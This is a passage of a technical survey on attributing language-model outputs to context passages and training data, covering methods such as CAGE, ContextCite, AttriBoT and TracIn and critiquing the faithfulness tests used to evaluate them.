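The tests didn't include transformers, so the effect on large language models is unknown. It could be large, since those models have many more layers, but some theoretical work suggests that links between layers weaken when a model has many possible outputs. Hong and colleagues also describe ASTRA, which starts from EK-FAC and refines its estimate step by step. It gave more accurate attributions than EK-FAC alone.

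### Influence through earlier sentences

Most context scores also omit the influence a passage has through earlier parts of the answer. To include it, CAGE builds a graph whose nodes are the sentences of the prompt and the answer, links each sentence to later answer sentences, and passes credit back along every path to the prompt.

In the library example, CAGE gave A 0.37 and B 0.63 of the credit for "She grew up in Norway." Suppose the model adds "So the answer is Norway", and 0.8 of the credit for this sentence goes to the previous one and 0.2 goes directly to B. The direct scores are then 0 for A and 0.2 for B. CAGE also counts each source's influence through the previous sentence, so A gets 0.8 × 0.37 ≈ 0.30 and B gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.63 ≈ 0.70.

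Walker and Ewetz give another example, in which a model has to list three of the five facts in its prompt. It lists the second, third and fifth. For the last two sentences, direct scores credit the third and fifth facts. CAGE also credits the second fact, which mattered because the model had to avoid repeating it.

CAGE's benefit depends on the scores used to build the graph. When the scores came from deleting sentences, CAGE raised coverage of the necessary sentences on maths problems by about 0.2 on all four models. With integrated gradients, the change ranged from −0.01 to +0.08.

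CAGE sets negative scores to zero, because multiplying them along a path would make the sign flip. A sentence that only made the answer less likely is therefore left out of the graph. CAGE also treats influences as additive, so the graph can show that an answer sentence drew on both passage B and an earlier sentence, but not whether the model needed both.

### The case for additive scores

Despite these problems, additive scores predict the effects of removals well on many tasks. On HotpotQA, where questions need several facts, AttriBoT found that a paragraph's score was close to the sum of its sentences' scores. In the tests with news summaries, ContextCite's weighted sum found more influential sentences than TokenShapley did.

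One reason is that many statements depend on only one or two sources, and most of the others have no effect that could interact with theirs. Explaining a short span also helps, because a single phrase may depend mainly on one passage even when the whole answer depends on several.

Additive scores can also rank subsets roughly correctly even when they don't describe the interaction. In both idealised cases, giving each source a score of one half yields an LDS of 0.82, so a high LDS doesn't show that sources act independently.

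You can measure interactions directly when the list of sources is short. Five sources have only 32 subsets, so 32 forward passes are enough to compute every Shapley value and every interaction among them. The list should come from a surrogate or from Shapley values, because leave-one-out may give low scores to both copies of a repeated fact. Running the test twice, once with the other sources in the prompt and once without them, also helps, because a copy left off the list could hide the effect of a copy on it.

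## What faithfulness tests show and miss

Several attribution methods use the same kinds of deletions as the top-k drop and the LDS, which gives them an advantage in these tests. Leave-one-out ranks sources by the top-1 drop itself, and ContextCite fits its weights to random deletions like those in the LDS.

Trinh and colleagues tested four methods with three models on two sets of questions and one set of news summaries. ContextCite had the highest LDS with every model on every dataset. TokenShapley, which never deletes anything from the model's prompt, had the lowest. AttriBoT, which approximates leave-one-out, had the largest top-1 drop on both Qwen models.

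On TyDi QA with Llama-3-8B, the top-1 drop was 64 for ContextCite and 39 for AttriBoT. Exact leave-one-out scores rank first the source whose removal causes the largest drop, so no other method can produce a larger drop at $k=1$. AttriBoT's scores therefore can't have been exact leave-one-out scores for the same sources and answers.

These tests measure the effect of deleting a passage. They are less useful for comparing a deletion method with one that works differently, because a low score may only mean that the second method measures something else.

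### Prompts with parts missing

Deletion tests also assume that a model processes a shortened prompt much as it processed the full one. A prompt with every other word missing is unlike the model's usual input, so its behaviour may reveal little about how it produced the original answer. Huang and Chan raise this objection, as do Sun and colleagues. Removing whole passages is probably less of a problem, since search systems return different numbers of passages in normal use.

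Huang and Chan build on an earlier test that removes tokens at random instead of cutting everything above a threshold:

1. Scale the token scores to lie between 0 and 1.
2. Keep each token's vector with a probability equal to its score, and otherwise replace it with zeros. A second version of the test does the reverse and tends to remove the high-scoring tokens.
3. Measure how far the probabilities for the next word move.
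4. Compare this with the change from replacing the whole prompt with zeros.

A flaw in this test is that methods that assign higher scores keep more words. On movie reviews, random scoring kept an average of 80 words, compared with 62 for Grad-ELLM and 18 for integrated gradients. In the version of the test that keeps high-scoring tokens, random scoring came second with 0.132, behind Grad-ELLM with 0.138 and ahead of the next best method with 0.089.

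To equalise the number of words, Huang and Chan raise every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$. They choose $\alpha$ separately for each method and prompt so that the average over the $m$ tokens equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$
\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi
$$

Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both rank the words in the same order, but the test would keep 1.5 words on average with the first method's scores and 1.07 with the second's. To reach a target average score of 0.357, the test squares the first method's scores and leaves the second's unchanged. The two methods then have the same scores and get the same test results. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and average the results.

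Under these fairer conditions, the methods beat random scores only when the target was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the tasks need many words or the methods rank the wrong words highest.

The researchers acknowledge that replacing vectors with zeros is still unnatural. On yes-or-no questions with Llama-3.1-8B, even random removal scored 1.89 on a scale where removing the whole prompt scores 1. Removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them, so the test must have been measuring something besides lost information.

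### Questions that reveal the source

Sun and colleagues designed prompts in which the answer reveals its source. One question asks where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The model would answer "Newport" from memory, but a passage in the prompt says Ankara, so an answer of "Ankara" shows that the model used the passage. If a second passage says Calgary, the answer also shows which passage the model used.

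The tests covered four methods on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Three of the methods were single-token replacement, integrated gradients, and the attention weights of one head in the last layer. The fourth was the paper's own method, MechLight, which finds the head that does most to favour the model's answer over the rival answer and uses that head's attention weights.

One test measured how much a method's five highest token scores reduce uncertainty about whether the answer came from the passage or from the model's memory. When a passage contradicted the model's memory, the typical reduction was about 20% for replacing tokens, 17% for MechLight, and 9% for both integrated gradients and attention. These last two methods had scored well on ordinary removal tests, so a good score on those tests doesn't mean that a method can show whether the model used a passage.

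Integrated gradients was much better at finding the answer word within the passage. Its median reciprocal rank for that word was 0.310, compared with 0.345 for MechLight and 0.175 for replacing tokens. It could often find "Ankara" without showing whether the model had relied on the word.

MechLight had an advantage in the test of whether an answer came from the passage or the model's memory. It picks an attention head that favours the passage's answer if the model gave that answer, and one that favours the remembered answer otherwise. The choice of head therefore depends on what the scores are supposed to reveal. The attention baseline may have been at a disadvantage because it had to use the last layer.

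All four methods did worse on long passages. Sun and colleagues looked at 50 failures from each of four datasets. In each failure, the model copied the answer but none of the top five tokens matched it. Those tokens were often punctuation, common words, names near the answer, or words from the question.

### Passages the model already knows

The questions in that study work because the passage and the model's memory disagree. Trinh and colleagues studied the case where they overlap, by controlling part of what the model knows:

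1. Fine-tune a copy of a model on a collection of cybersecurity texts. They did this with Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B.
2. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, choose three relevant passages from those texts and three from texts that were not in the fine-tuning data.
3. Have GPT-4o smooth the six passages into one document, with markers that preserve the label of each.
4. Run the attribution methods on the original model and the copy, and compare the results.

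When the models answered without any passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. The fine-tuned copies had clearly learned the material. The original models' scores suggest that they had already learned some of it, so the labels describe only what fine-tuning added.

Two of the measures use the original model's accuracy instead of the probability of its answer. Sufficiency is how much of the benefit of the full document remains with only the top $k$ passages. Necessity is how much of it disappears without them:

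$$
\text{sufficiency} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{top }k} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}, \qquad
\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without top }k}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{all}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{none}}}
$$

Suppose accuracy is 50% with no passages, 80% with all six, 74% with only the top passage and 71% with the other five. The top passage alone provides 24 of the 30 points gained with all six, so its sufficiency is 0.8. Removing it loses 9 of those points, so its necessity is 0.3. The top passage is nearly enough by itself, but the others can largely replace it.

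The third measure, consistency, compares a method's ranking for the original model with its ranking for the copy. It takes the share of passages that the two top-1 lists have in common, then the two top-2 lists, and so on, and gives each step half the weight of the one before. The results for Qwen3-8B with $k=1$ were:

| Method | Sufficiency | Necessity | Consistency | LDS on three other datasets |
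|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| AttriBoT | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| TracLLM | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| TokenShapley | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.56 |

Across all three models, consistency ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. Two random orders of six passages would average about 0.32, so in the worst cases fine-tuning changed the rankings nearly as much as shuffling them. ContextCite and AttriBoT still had a very high LDS, but those figures come from different questions, so the two results may not hold for the same prompts.

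TracLLM was best at finding a passage that was enough by itself. The figures for Llama-3-8B are less reliable. Most are multiples of one eighth, such as 0.25, 0.38 and 0.75, which suggests that the passages changed only a few answers.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether scores can show which passages a copy of the model had trained on. They used questions that the copy could answer without passages and the original model could not. The rules for labeling passages differed by method, but each treated a low score as a sign that the copy already knew the passage. The best result was 52% of labels correct, compared with 50% for guessing. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped, because the scores for passages the copy had trained on overlapped almost completely with the scores for those it hadn't.

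This result depends heavily on the choice of questions. The copy could answer every question without any passages, so a method that measures the effect of removing passages would be unlikely to score the two kinds differently.

For consistency, Trinh and colleagues want a passage's score to stay the same when the model learns its content. But if the score is meant to measure what changed this particular output, it should fall, because the fine-tuned copy no longer depends on the passage. A low score is a mistake only if the score is meant to measure what supports the answer.

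A simple way to find out why a passage scored low is to measure the answer's probability without any passages. In the library example, "Norway" has a probability of only 0.04 without passages, so passage C's low score means it didn't help. If that probability were 0.9, low scores for all three passages would be weak evidence about whether they support the answer.

### Looking for memory in the hidden states

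In two papers, one group looked for signs of memory inside the model. For *The Attribution Blind Spot* (May 2026), Yu, Xing and colleagues ran nine models with and without a document in the prompt and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. They trained a classifier on these differences to tell documents in a model's training data from other documents.

Yu, Xing and colleagues measured success by AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random training document higher than a random document from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier reached 0.71 to 0.95, while tests based on the probability the model assigned to the text reached at most 0.60. They stressed that these results didn't show which source the model had used for any single answer.

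The labels were a weakness. The study assumed that Wikipedia text from before March 2017 was in the training data and text from after February 2018 was not, so a classifier could do well by detecting differences between older and newer text.

In October, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) published a second paper with the same main title, using models whose training data are public. For five Pythia models, they compared texts that the model had already trained on with texts scheduled for later in the same shuffled sequence. The AUC was 0.505 to 0.510, no better than chance. For OLMo-2-7B, the AUC was 0.508, though that test could reliably detect only an AUC of about 0.57 or more. The Pythia models had at most 2.8 billion parameters, so a larger model might still show a signal, but the earlier results are no longer good evidence of one.

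When a passage contradicted the model's memory, hidden states were more informative than ContextCite scores. The second paper compared a prompt containing a false passage with one containing a true passage. Across 112 cases, the size of the difference in hidden states predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B would follow the false passage, with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 for ContextCite scores.

Yu, Xing and colleagues also moved Llama's hidden states in a fixed direction, which made it switch from its remembered answer to the passage's answer in 24 of 110 cases. These results don't identify the source of an answer when the passage and the model's memory agree.

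### Asking the model for its source

You can also ask a model whether it took its answer from the document or already knew it. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the reply to this question, using 155 simple facts and four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In one case, a document says that the capital of France is Tokyo. The model answers "Tokyo" and, when asked, says that it used the document.

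One experiment changed the model's cached keys and values after it had answered but before it was asked about the source. Deleting the document's part of the cache, or replacing it with an unrelated document, never changed the model's reply about the source. The model could quote the replacement document, so it had access to the change.

Afendulev and colleagues then copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from one run to another. For example, two runs might both answer "Paris", one with a document containing that answer and the other with a sentence about snow. The reply always matched the run that the copied cache came from, even though the words of the question and answer were the same in both runs and the document stayed in place.

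The models therefore seem to rely on information stored while they were answering, rather than checking the document again. Their replies could still be wrong, and the study can't show how often, because it kept only runs in which the model had given the expected reply before any changes. The expected reply was also "the document" whenever the document stated the answer. A model would say "Paris" without the document, so the stored information may record only that a supporting document was present.

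### Retraining on random subsets

For training data, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) compares the summed attribution scores of the examples in each random subset with the output of a model retrained on that subset. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025), for example, trained a model from scratch on each of 100 random halves of the data.

Two models trained on the same half will still differ, because training starts from random parameters or uses the data in a random order. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this noise as a ratio $\lambda$: the variance due to random training divided by the variance due to the choice of data. It was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for BERT and 0.39 for GPT-2. If a study averages $R$ models for each subset, the measured correlation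 is

$$
\rho_{\text{measured}} \;=\; \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}
$$

In the image test, the measured correlation would be only 48% of the true correlation with one model per subset, and 77% with five. For GPT-2, the figures are 85% and 96%. The formula is exact for ordinary correlation and approximate for the rank correlation in the LDS. For a given test question, the noise shrinks every method's score by the same factor. Comparisons within one study are therefore fairly safe, but a method that scores 0.4 in one study may be better than one that scores 0.5 in another.

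Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by training at least two models on each subset. The differences between models trained on the same data give an estimate of the noise, which they subtract from the total variance. This reproduced the usual five-model LDS with two to five times fewer training runs. Using too few subsets also biases the rank correlation. With a correction for that bias, 32 subsets gave results as accurate as 96 had without it.

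The tests still require a lot of computation. Checking the corrections took 12,000 trained image classifiers, 8,000 BERT models and 8,000 GPT-2 models. The GPT-2 models had only 124 million parameters, and each started from an existing model and trained on half of 4,656 short texts. Repeating this with the full training of a large language model would be impractical.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that LDS tests only sums of scores. Even when measured precisely, it therefore misses interactions between documents, just as it misses interactions between passages.

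### Errors in following a training run

Some methods, such as TracIn, estimate a document's influence by following the training run. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared such estimates with a more precise kind of retraining. They left out one example at one training step, repeated the rest of the run exactly, and measured the change in the final model's loss.

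A large part of the error came from assuming the wrong optimizer. The usual formulas assume plain gradient descent, in which each step depends only on the current gradient. Most language models train with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. Leaving out an example therefore changes later steps through those averages too. Deng and colleagues derived a new formula for AdamW. The rank correlations with the measured effects include:

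| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect on the parameters as linear. In tests on small image classifiers, this error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining. The estimates are therefore least reliable for documents the model saw early in a long run. Deng and colleagues also give a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. These error estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error.

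A test that removes an example from a single training step doesn't remove the influence of later steps where the model saw the example again. It therefore doesn't measure what would happen if the example had never been in the training data.

### Agreement between methods

If retraining takes too much computation, you can at least check whether different methods give similar rankings. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods across seven models and five tasks, using 1,000 documents for each combination. The methods use gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words.

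Methods of the same type tended to agree with each other more than with methods of other types. The full rankings from gradients and from text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. This pattern was broadly similar across models and tasks. Because no models were retrained, the study can't show which rankings were right, but it shows that the choice of method can largely determine which documents rank highest.

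Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only for methods of the same type. Plain gradients predicted well which document influence functions would rank higher, even though the average correlation between the two methods' full rankings was close to zero. They conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of documents while disagreeing on the full ranking.

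A simpler explanation is that the prediction uses only the difference between the two documents' scores, and a separate model for each test question learns whether to keep the first method's order or reverse it. An accuracy of 75% can therefore mean that the two methods put three quarters of the pairs in the same order or in the opposite order. If accuracy is high but the average correlation is near zero, the methods must agree on some questions and give roughly reversed rankings on others. One method could then replace the other only if you knew which case applied to a given question.
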